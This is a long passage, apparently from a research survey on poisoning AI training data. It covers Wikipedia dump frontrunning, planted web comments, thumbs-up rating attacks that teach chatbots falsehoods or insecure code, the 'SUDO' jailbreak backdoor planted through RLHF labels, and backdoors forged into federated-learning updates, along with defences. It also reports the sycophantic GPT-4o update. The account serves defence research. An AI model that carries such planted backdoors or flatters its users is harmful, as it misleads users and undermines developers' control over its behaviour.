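Autoconfirmed status takes little effort to earn. Ten small edits might take less than an hour, and an attacker who knows the dump schedule can register a week ahead. Extended confirmed status takes more work. At two minutes an edit, 500 edits would take about 17 hours, spread over at least a month, and other editors could notice a pattern in them. The work also grows with the number of accounts. Ten accounts would need 100 edits in total to become autoconfirmed and 5,000 to become extended confirmed.

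How much an older account helps an attacker depends on the target. Administrators mostly protect pages that attract vandalism or disputes, so an attacker who only needs a few hundred articles on any subject can avoid protected pages. An attacker who wants to change what a model learns about one controversial politician may find the article protected, and would then need an older account to edit it.

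Registering hides an attacker's IP address from most of the people who patrol for vandalism, but it leaves a permanent public list of edits under one name, so editors who catch one bad edit can check all the others. Administrators and members of a special viewer group can see the IP address behind a temporary account, according to Wikipedia's page on temporary accounts. They can also list everything that temporary accounts have done from that address. Only a smaller group, called CheckUsers, can look up the address behind a registered account.

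An administrator's account would be the most useful to an attacker, but the community grants that role only to experienced editors it trusts. Stealing an administrator's password would probably be quicker than earning the role. The thief could change an article and then protect it, so that only other administrators could undo the edit. But administrators' actions are publicly logged, and a strange change to a protected page would probably attract attention.

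### Edits that nobody removes

The largest benefit of an established account may be that its edits last longer, because other editors may look less closely at changes from someone with a long and useful history. This is an inference, as Carlini and colleagues did not separate reversion times by type of account. If this is right, the attacker has less need to predict when a dump will be taken, since an edit that survives for months will appear in every dump taken during that time.

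Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied edits intended to last. A volunteer group called Pro-Animal Wikipedians had made 125 edits to 115 articles, adding sourced material about animal welfare to pages on subjects such as restaurant chains and politicians. The edits followed Wikipedia's rules, and the paper presents them as advocacy rather than an attack, but a group with worse intentions could use the same method.

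The researchers fine-tuned a small, 1-billion-parameter language model on 118 passages from these edits and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. They then estimated how much removing each passage from the training data would change the model's predictions. In each of five training runs, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare all came from the group's edits. For general questions about the same organisations and people, four to six of the top ten came from the group's edits, about what chance would produce.

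This is weak evidence about large models. Half of the training passages came from the group, a far larger share than any editor could supply in pretraining. The comparison passages were not about animal welfare, so other writing on the subject might have had the same influence. The study also measured the model's predictions, not what a chatbot tells its users. One of its authors, Gnauck, belongs to the group. The study does show that text can influence a model without containing anything an editor would have reason to revert.

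### Defences for datasets and snapshots

Carlini and colleagues recommended that publishers defend against expired domains by storing a cryptographic hash of each image for downloaders to check. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes, and the researchers gave img2dataset, the most widely used download tool, an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes.

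One reason may be that the check rejects a lot of harmless data, including images that a website has only resized or saved in another format. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset called CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would lose about two-thirds of the dataset. The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The authors replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked it.

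Hashes can't catch a malicious edit that is already in the dump, so the paper proposed two changes to the dump to counter frontrunning. One is that Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker could not predict when to edit. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism, so a randomly timed edit would be live for only about a tenth of the day. The researchers calculated that this would protect 89.5% of articles.

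That figure assumes the attacker does not use Sybil accounts to restore the edit each time someone removes it. Having many accounts matters most here, because blocking one does not stop the others. Administrators could respond by semi-protecting the article, which would shut out temporary and new accounts but not autoconfirmed ones the attacker had prepared in advance.

The other proposal was to hold each dump before releasing it and apply any reversions made in the meantime. In the team's data, editors made half their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day would therefore leave about a fifth as much vandalism as waiting five minutes. Wikipedia could apply only trusted moderators' changes during the wait, since an attacker could otherwise use that time to delete good material. It would have to decide which accounts to trust, and extended confirmed status may be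 too easy to earn for that purpose.

Both methods work less well for articles with little activity and for languages with few moderators. Neither stops a false statement that looks reasonable to the people checking it.

Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It has since changed its dumps, though apparently for other reasons. The dump due on 20 January 2026 did not start, and an engineer confirmed on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker, that this was deliberate. Wikimedia now offers a new type of export and describes the old dumps as deprecated. The engineering task for the new system, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, lists guaranteed service levels as a benefit of the move.

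Removing the mid-month dump gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but it does not randomise the order of articles or delay new edits. The new system may also process articles differently, so the 2022 timing estimates, and the 6.5% that depends on them, may no longer apply. Developers can also use other sources, such as Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's content in bulk. It publishes a separate snapshot in English and French for machine learning and updated it in May 2026.

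### Comment forms on other websites

Even perfect protection of Wikipedia would secure only a small part of most training sets. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training dataset. That share somewhat understates Wikipedia's influence, because developers often give it extra weight in training. Graf and colleagues instead studied the comment sections of ordinary websites, measuring whether a planted comment would get through the filters developers apply to crawled pages.

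Researchers examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of the pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones, then ran the copies through the tools used to build Dolma 3. The text-extraction tool kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the later filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The number of pages needed may be higher, because the researchers could not see which sites block automated comments.

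In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comments, 23% let anyone comment without creating an account. If planted comments survive equally well on those pages, an attacker with no accounts would have a success rate of about 0.03% and need to try more than 800,000 pages. Accounts would let the attacker comment on the rest, and the attacker might not need one for every website. Facebook's comment system appeared on 19% of the pages, so a single Facebook account could work on many sites.

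Graf and colleagues also trained models to test whether such comments have an effect. They wrote question-and-answer comments that favoured one company over a rival, and made them 0.001% of the training text. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the favoured company in 63.7% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training to follow instructions, the difference shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3.

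The paper suggests that websites require a login to comment, limit how fast people can post, and use moderation tools to flag repetitive comments. A login requirement would block comments from people without accounts, but an attacker could still register wherever registration is free.

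## Users whose ratings train the model

An attacker who plants text on Wikipedia or in a comment section can't be sure that a developer will collect it. Some chatbot companies deliberately collect their users' ratings, so rating answers is a more direct way to influence the model. The account is often free and seems to permit very little, since its holder can only ask questions and give the model's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an attacker with only those permissions could make a model assert false claims and write insecure code.

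### How a rating changes the model

Preference tuning means training a model on people's judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

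Newer methods train the chatbot on the judgements directly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Hillel and colleagues mainly used KTO. For each rated answer it calculates a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

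loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

The rating f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term r is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability in a copy of the model saved before tuning. The term z measures how far the model's answers in general have moved from the copy's. The constant β (0.1 in these experiments) sets how much these changes count, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

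Suppose the saved copy gives a certain answer half the time and the tuned model gives it three-quarters of the time. Then r is ln(0.75 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.41. The higher probability lowers the loss if a user upvoted the answer, so training encourages it, and raises the loss if the user downvoted it, so training discourages it. The formula doesn't take into account who gave the rating or whether they meant it.

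### Getting the model to write the false answer

Developers had several reasons to consider training on user ratings safe. Thousands of honest ratings should dilute a few malicious ones, and earlier research suggested that preference tuning changes a model's tone and style more than its knowledge. Users also can't supply the text that the model trains on, whereas most earlier attacks on preference data assumed an attacker who controlled both the question and the answer.

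An attacker who can rate only the model's own answers can still dictate what they say, because a user can ask a chatbot to say almost anything. Suppose an attacker wants the model to claim that a "wag", an invented creature, is a real animal. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and reply with one of two sentences, either that a wag is an animal from the African jungle or that it is not a recognised species. The attacker then upvotes the false sentence when it appears and downvotes the true one.

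The attacker can upvote the false sentence only when the model produces it, and the coin flip makes that happen often enough. It also leaves room for training to make the sentence more likely, whereas if the attacker told the model to repeat the sentence, the model would already be almost certain to produce it.

Models follow the instruction closely enough, though not perfectly. Of the two models in the study, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the false sentence in about 47% of trials, and Zephyr-7B included it in 68% of its responses, sometimes along with other text. The team also found a fairly even split with GPT-5, a much larger commercial model, but did not train it on the results.

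### Ratings compared with direct access

In the main experiment, the team tuned Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 rated examples. The poisoning ratio, here the attacker's share of these examples, was 10%. The other 90% came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users. The team ran cross-checks on Qwen.

The researchers also ran the attack with direct access to the training set, which let the attacker pair the plain question "What is a wag?" with a false answer and attach a thumbs-up, without any coin flip. The table compares the two levels of access.

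| | Direct access to the training set | Prompts and ratings only |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Question, answer and rating | Question and rating |
| False claim chosen in multiple-choice tests (5% before the attack) | 97% | 51%, or 65% with the target question added |
| False claim made in answer to open questions | 93% | No clear effect with up to 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000; 16% with 5,000 out of 10,000 |

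The 51% and 65% come from two versions of the rating attack. In the weaker version, the attacker's prompt contained only the coin-flip instruction. In the stronger version, it ended with "What is a Wag?" so that the model would connect the false sentence with a question other people might ask.

Each multiple-choice question offered two answers, so a model that guessed would pick the false one about half the time. The weaker attack therefore seems to have removed the model's preference for the true answer without making it favor the false one much. The stronger attack had a larger effect, but its 65% is still far below 97%.

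The gap between direct access and ratings alone is much wider for open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. With direct access, the attacker made the model assert the falsehood almost every time. With ratings alone, the model went back to its original answers even when the attacker supplied 40% of 5,000 examples. The false claim began to appear only in a preliminary run where the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, and no ordinary user supplies that much of a company's feedback.

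Both attackers could get the same false sentence into the training data with a thumbs-up, so the difference probably comes from the prompts. A model trained on rated coin flips can learn to say "animal" when asked for a coin flip without learning to say it when asked what a wag is. In this experiment, write access to the dataset helped mainly because it let the attacker leave the coin flip out of the prompts.

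The rating-only results may also slightly overstate what an attacker could achieve. Hillel and colleagues simulated the feedback logs with a script that combined prompts, ratings and answers generated in advance. They measured separately how often models obey the coin-flip instruction. A real attacker would have to collect the answers one conversation at a time, and some would contain refusals or extra text.

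The attack was also much weaker under DPO. Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% in multiple-choice tests, measured against the model before any tuning, and 5% on open questions. They call this comparable to KTO, but the KTO figures were 51% and 65%. The DPO result shows that the vulnerability is not unique to one training method, though it may be far less serious under some methods than others.

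### False news and insecure code

The wag is an invented animal, so little that the model had already learned conflicted with claims about it. The researchers also tried false financial headlines about real organisations, such as one reporting a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500 share index. Before the attack, the model picked the false headline in 34% of multiple-choice tests, and the attacker's ratings raised this to 80.7%.

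Hillel and colleagues also tested lower poisoning ratios with the same headlines. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, or about 1%, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as it did in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while honest ratings on other subjects push it in unrelated directions and do little to cancel the effect.

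This is the strongest evidence that dilution fails to protect a model, but it comes from multiple-choice tests. On open questions, the false headlines worked no better than the wag and had an effect only at very high volumes. The result shows that a few ratings can change which of two statements the model prefers, but not that the model will tell users who ask about the stock market that it has crashed.

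To make the model write insecure code, the attacker asked for short programs that fetch data from a website and upvoted those containing the setting "verify=False". This setting turns off the check that the program has reached the genuine website, which makes the data easier to intercept. With the standard 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended coding tasks and chose it in 53% of multiple-choice tests.

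The researchers think this happened because the model could already write this code. Ratings only had to make it do so more often, whereas a claim about wags requires the model to learn something new and override its usual answer. If so, an attacker who can only rate answers is best placed to amplify a model's existing faults. Insecure code is a worrying example because the program still works, so a user who tests it would see nothing wrong.

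None of these attacks noticeably reduced the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning. A developer who checked only such benchmarks before releasing the model would probably miss the attack's effects.

### What an annotator's account adds

Companies also pay people to judge answers, and an annotator's account seems to give an attacker more power than a customer's. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a malicious annotator who writes prompts and marks which of two answers is better. An outsider could get the same permissions by stealing an annotator's password.

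The annotator can't write the answers either, so the role itself allows little more than a chatbot account does. But the annotator sees answers from a model that has not yet had safety training, so harmful text is easy to obtain. The developer also expects harmful prompts at this stage, because it is teaching the model to refuse them. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the same prompts when training the chatbot.

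To create a backdoor that would work on any harmful request, the attacker would write a harmful prompt, add the trigger word "SUDO" and mark the more harmful answer as the better one. The researchers simulated this by taking an existing set of human judgements from Anthropic, adding the trigger to some of the prompts and swapping their labels. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on this data, using both stages of RLHF.

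Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, the share of test cases in which the reward model scored the safe answer higher fell from about 75% to 44%. Without the trigger, it worked as well as before. But the backdoor reached the finished chatbot only when the attacker controlled about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations. A share of 3% was enough if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, or if the developer ran the last stage of training twice.

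When the attack worked, adding one word to a request made the chatbot comply with harmful instructions, including on subjects that the poisoned data never mentioned. This gave the attacker much more power than planting a false fact would. It is unclear how much of that power came from the annotator's position, because Hillel and colleagues did not try to plant a backdoor and used different training methods.

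The two studies also disagree about what the attacker needs. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. In their experiment, two passes over data with 3% poison worked less well than one pass with 5%, even though the model saw more poisoned prompts. But repeating prompts isn't the same as adding new ones, and unlike Hillel and colleagues, they did not hold the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean data. The later experiment is therefore the better test of dilution, but it covers a simpler attack and has no reinforcement-learning stage, which is where small amounts of poison failed to carry over from the reward model to the chatbot in the earlier study.

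### Spam reports at Gmail

Spammers have used false feedback against Gmail's spam filter. Gmail users can mark a message as spam or "not spam", and Google uses these reports to improve the filter. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, counted at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018.

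Only someone logged in to a mailbox can report what arrives there, so the spammers needed accounts, probably a lot of them. *The War Against Spam*, an older Google paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, shows that spammers were already creating thousands of Gmail accounts automatically, mostly to send spam. When Google made new users solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups), the spammers passed the puzzles to people, some of whom did not know what the solutions were for.

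Taylor and colleagues also explain that Google calculated a reputation for each sending address and website domain by counting how much spam came from it, based partly on users' reports. It immediately labelled mail from senders with very poor reputations as spam. Reports also supplied examples for training new filter rules. Many people rarely or never reported anything, and few checked their spam folders for mistakes, so an organised group's reports presumably made up a larger share of the total, particularly of "not spam" reports.

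The campaigns show that attackers thought false reports were worth the effort, but Bursztein does not say how many accounts took part or whether any campaign changed what the filter let through. Research suggested that the method could work on a simpler filter. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, useless with access to 1% of its training messages.

Besides limiting how much each user contributes, Bursztein recommends running a newly trained filter alongside the old one and comparing their decisions on the same mail. He also recommends a "golden dataset" of messages that any new version must classify correctly before release. Both methods apply fairly well to chatbots, but a golden dataset can only catch changes on the subjects it covers. Developers can easily collect examples of well-known spam, but they wouldn't think to test a chatbot on whether a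 wag is an animal.

### How providers use ratings

The experiments matter only if companies train on their users' ratings, as OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, does. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of several changes in the update was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

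OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Nobody attacked ChatGPT in this case, and the ratings came from a vast number of ordinary users, so the episode is weak evidence of what one account could do. It does show that ratings were used to train a leading commercial model, with enough weight to help change its behaviour. It also fits the coding experiment, where ratings strengthened a tendency the model already had.

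OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers said that the model felt slightly wrong. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. An attack with a narrow target could be harder to notice, because the model's behavior would change only on that subject.

Meta gives ratings a much smaller role in at least one product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators. Meta also trained smaller models to predict whether a user would give an answer a thumbs-up or keep talking, but decided not to use these predictions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.

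Meta used predictions of users' thumbs-ups only to help rank several candidate answers, from which it chose examples for fine-tuning. It limited their use because the ratings were biased, not because it feared attackers. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to maximize thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. They also tended not to give one for a useful clarifying question.

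This design would make the coin-flip attack harder. Meta generates new answers to the user's prompt and picks among them, so the user's rating doesn't apply directly to the text the chatbot trains on. An attacker would have to alter the thumbs-up predictor enough to change which answer Meta picks. To increase variety, Meta also discarded prompts that were too similar to one another, which would probably remove most copies of a repeated coin-flip instruction.

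Nie and colleagues cover one company's entertainment product up to April 2025, so their account doesn't establish what happens elsewhere. Their account and OpenAI's show that the same thumbs-up button can have very different effects depending on how the company uses the ratings. Neither ordinary users nor attackers can tell from the button how much a rating counts.

### Whether the attack would work on a large chatbot

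The *LLM Hypnosis* result is open to criticism because the models tested are tiny by commercial standards. A larger model's existing knowledge might be harder to overwrite, or the model might learn a planted claim from fewer examples. Rando and Tramèr found no difference in robustness between 7 and 13 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to support predictions about much larger systems. The GPT-5 test shows only that a large model will play the coin-flip game.

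A poisoning ratio of 10% is also unrealistic for one person on a popular service. The 1% experiment partly addresses this problem, but at scale it matters a lot whether the attack depends on the share of malicious ratings or on their number. Suppose a company tunes its model on a million ratings. If an attacker needs 1% of them, that is 10,000 malicious ratings. If the attack depends on the number instead, 100 might be enough, and one determined user could produce those in a few days. Hillel and colleagues tested up to 10,000 clean examples, so applying their result to a million ratings is a guess.

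Another obstacle is that a company with millions of conversations may train on only a small sample of them. If it randomly kept one rating in every hundred, the attacker would need to submit about 10,000 to get 100 into the training set, even before any filtering. That would probably take Sybil accounts, so the attack's feasibility would depend on how easily the attacker could create them.

These objections weaken the claim that a single free account can change what a commercial chatbot states as fact. Even in the laboratory, ratings alone rarely made a small model repeat a new falsehood when answering an open question. The objections apply less to the insecure-code attack, which worked on open tasks with 200 examples and did not require the model to learn a falsehood. Nobody has shown publicly that either attack works on a commercial service. Hillel and colleagues say they contacted major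 providers but could not evaluate their private safeguards.

### Filtering malicious feedback

*LLM Hypnosis* tests no defences. Researchers published several relevant ones in 2026, but most deal with attackers who have different permissions.

Screening training data for suspicious examples can fail badly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones and tried to find the poisoned ones with three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as a judge. Most configurations found none, because the poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers. A coin-flip prompt looks stranger, and a developer who knew about the attack could search for it. But the attacker can change the wording, and Hillel and colleagues found that several versions of the prompt worked.

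Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, avoid having to recognise the poison. Their attacker can reverse the winner and loser in some of the pairs used for DPO. For each pair, the defender calculates how much a reversal would change training:

score = β × (distance between the two answers)

One defence scores each pair of answers using the distance between the lists of numbers that describe them. This distance is the same whichever answer the user preferred, so an attacker can't hide a pair by swapping its label. The defender estimates the largest number of pairs the attacker could have reversed, then removes that many of the highest-scoring pairs or gives them less weight. This limits the damage from the worst possible attack, but it also discards honest judgements, often the most informative ones.

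The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified kind of model, and Yang and colleagues ran only preliminary tests on small models of other kinds. They also assume that the attacker changes labels on existing pairs, but an attacker with a chatbot account can write new prompts and so has some control over which pairs exist.

Another approach is to clean every example without deciding which ones are malicious. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite each training example, using similar harmless examples as a guide. Across five backdoor attacks on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, this cut the attacks' average success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. In their timing test, the whole process took 38.5% longer than with no defence.

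Rewriting might strip the coin-flip instruction out of a prompt, but Halloran and Bhatt did not test it on attacks that use only ratings. A thumbs-up applies to the answer that the user saw, so if the developer rewrites that answer, it is unclear whether the rating still holds. Rewriting could even help the attacker if it removed the instruction but kept the false answer. The training data would then pair a plain question with an upvoted falsehood, which is what the attacker with direct access was able to write.

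Even if a filter removed every dishonest rating, users would still control the prompts. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) demonstrates this on votes from LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots and the votes determine a public ranking. The researchers manipulated the ranking by adding copies of genuine votes, but only in the language where their chosen model ranked highest against its rivals. The study concerns rankings, not training, but a group of users could presumably skew the feedback a company collects in the same way, without giving any false ratings.

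A developer can avoid the problem by not using people's judgements. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that generates several answers to each prompt and favours the better ones. If a fixed rule scores the answers, for instance by checking the result of a calculation, attackers have no ratings to poison. GRPO does not provide this protection by itself. Meta used a version of it for its AI characters, but scored the answers with a reward model trained on human preferences. Companies ask for ratings largely because no simple rule can check whether an answer was clear, tactful or enjoyable to read.

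## Enrolled devices in federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its owners. A server sends the current model to a group of phones, each phone trains it further on its own data, and the server averages the results into a new model. Google uses this method to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri. An attacker whose phone is enrolled can send changes to the model's parameters, whereas a chatbot user who rates answers can influence only how often the model repeats text it has already written. The phones never upload what people typed or said, which protects privacy but also prevents the server from checking what a phone trained on.

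In cross-device federated learning, thousands or even billions of phones are enrolled, and the server picks a small random sample for each round of training. In cross-silo federated learning, between two and about 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, take part in every round. A hospital has to sign a contract before joining, while a phone's owner may only have to install an app.

### Two permissions in one enrolment

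The owner of an enrolled phone can change the data on it, for instance by typing false sentences into the keyboard. The phone's training software then computes an update from the false data as usual. An owner who takes control of that software, by rooting the phone (gaining administrator rights over its operating system) or running a modified copy of the app, can send the server any update. Researchers call the first attack data poisoning and the second model poisoning.

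The server grants the same permission to submit an update in both cases. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, noted that existing systems did not check whether a participant had trained correctly. Only the software on the phone keeps its owner from sending an arbitrary update, and an attacker who has the phone can change that software.

Changing the data is weaker than forging the update because real training can't produce every possible update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a component that outputs the larger of two numbers. Training calculates how much the output changes relative to a small change in one input, and for this component the result is always 0 or 1, whatever the data. An attacker who forges the update can replace that result with any number, and can also make the whole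 update large enough to outweigh everyone else's.

### How one update can outweigh the rest

Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked out how large that update must be. Call the current model G, which is a long list of numbers. Each selected participant i trains it into a local model L_i and sends back the difference, L_i − G. If n is the total number of participants and h is a rate chosen by the server, then:

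new model = G + (h/n) × sum of (L_i − G)

The sum covers only the participants selected in that round. If the server selects 10 participants out of 100 and sets h to 10, the result is a plain average of the 10 local models. A lower h makes the model change more slowly.

Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model, X, and wants it to become the new model. Replacing "new model" with X and solving for the attacker's own difference gives:

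attacker's difference = (n/h) × (X − G) − sum of the other participants' differences

The attacker can't see the other devices' differences, but late in training these point in many directions and mostly cancel out. The attacker can therefore treat their sum as zero and send (n/h) × (X − G), where the factor n/h undoes the server's division. An attacker who doesn't know n or h can keep increasing the factor and check each new model from the server for the backdoor.

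In an example with a single parameter, there are 100 participants, h is 1, and the parameter is currently 2.0. The attacker wants it to be 2.5, a difference of 0.5. The nine honest participants selected in the same round send differences that add up to 0.3.

| What the attacker sends | What the server adds for it | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, unscaled | 0.005 | 2.008 |
| 50, scaled by 100 | 0.5 | 2.503 |
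| 50, cut to 1 by a limit on update size | 0.01 | 2.013 |

The limit in the last row removes 98% of the attack's effect. But the attacker could still reach the target with 50 updates at the limit if honest participants did not push the parameter back. With 10 participants selected per round, one device would need about 500 rounds to be selected 50 times, while ten devices would need about 50 rounds. Under the limit, an attack that needed only a single device therefore needs many devices or a lot of time.

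Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the scaled attack, with a factor of 100, on two models. One classified small photographs, and the attacker wanted it to label certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. The other predicted the next word in Reddit posts, and the attacker wanted it to complete chosen sentences with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". When the server selected one attacker in one round, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time in the new model, whereas data poisoning by one participant in one round failed. The backdoored model did its normal task as well as before, and the backdoor faded as honest participants kept training.

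Attackers who took part repeatedly also did much better by forging updates than by poisoning data. In the word-prediction test, controlling eight of about 80,000 participants (0.01%) was enough for the backdoor to work half the time on average. To get the same result with data poisoning, attackers needed 400 participants (50 times as many) according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5% (about 2,000) according to its results.

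The single-round result depends on the server selecting the attacker's device, which might never happen to one phone among a billion. Backdoors planted early in training also soon faded. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that developers keep training these models after release, so an attacker gets repeated chances. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) nevertheless treats one-shot replacement as less realistic than several participants submitting backdoored updates over many rounds, an attack that needs no high-privilege access.

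### Limiting or filtering updates

Instead of plain averaging, a server can use robust aggregation, a rule that restricts unusual updates. The table compares five such rules with plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the accuracy figures using 1,000 simulated devices and no attack, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

| Rule | What the server does | Accuracy without an attack |
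|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages all updates | 86.6% |
| Norm-bounding | Shrinks any update above a size limit, then averages | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, drops the highest and lowest values, then averages | 86.6% |
| Median | For each parameter, takes the middle value | 84.2% |
| Multi-Krum | Selects updates that lie close to others, then averages them | 86.2% |
| Krum | Uses only the single update closest to its neighbours | 46.9% |

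An update's norm is its overall size, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Norm-bounding takes little more computation than averaging, but Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs if 5,000 devices take part in a round.

Filtering in federated learning can discard useful updates, because honest phones hold very different data and some of their updates look unusual. Even without an attack, combining updates with a median rule lowered the accuracy of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor from 19.3% to 16.2%. They also found that Krum, a rule that selects a single submitted model, helps a backdoor attacker, who can submit a model very close to the current one and have the server adopt it whole.

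Researchers tested limits on the size of each participant's update as part of differential privacy, a technique that also adds random noise to hide individual contributions. The server has to tell participants the limit, so an attacker can scale an update to just below it. Some backdoors still worked when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. A tighter limit with more noise stopped them but made the model much worse at its normal task.

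### Tests under production conditions

By 2021, many researchers believed that a single malicious participant could ruin a model trained by plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that this belief came from unrealistic experiments. Earlier studies of attacks meant to reduce a model's overall accuracy typically used 50 to 100 participants and let the attacker control 20–50% of them. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 25% would mean taking over about 250 million phones.

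After consulting surveys and practitioners, the team set a limit of 0.1% of devices for data poisoning. For model poisoning it was 0.01%, since the attacker must break into each device. They tested handwritten characters (FEMNIST), CIFAR-10 and records of customers' purchases (Purchase), using existing attacks and stronger ones of their own. The paper's introduction gives these results for plain averaging:

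| Dataset | Simulated devices | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning. Two of the model-poisoning results above show losses of 9 or 10 points, which would be serious for a commercial product, so the claim that plain averaging is "highly robust" seems overstated.

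The case for simple defences is stronger. With norm-bounding, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, no attack at these realistic levels reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and in most settings this held even when the attacker controlled 1% of devices. In a longer run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of devices forging updates, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm-bounding and did not fall with the other two rules. Limiting how much data each device could contribute also worked well against data poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that norm-bounding was enough for production systems and questioned the need for rules that require more computation.

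Random selection explains much of the result. In the FEMNIST test, the server chose 50 devices in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of devices are compromised, compromised devices are chosen only two or three times in the whole run. But real systems may use up to 5,000 devices per round, according to the paper, and about two in five rounds of that size would include at least one compromised device at the same 0.01% rate. Under plain averaging, one forged update can stop the model from learning, so the figures in the table may not hold for larger rounds.

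The measure of damage also favours the defender, because the researchers scored each attacked run by the best accuracy the model reached in any round. A model that the attacker ruined near the end could still score well. This is fair if the developer keeps earlier versions of the model and notices the drop in accuracy.

The tests covered only attacks on general accuracy, which is their most important limit. According to the paper's appendix, simple data poisoning can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although similar poisoning has no effect on general accuracy even without a defence. Norm-bounding may therefore stop an attacker from ruining a keyboard's suggestions without stopping one who wants the keyboard to recommend a particular brand after a particular phrase.

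### Attacks that push in one direction

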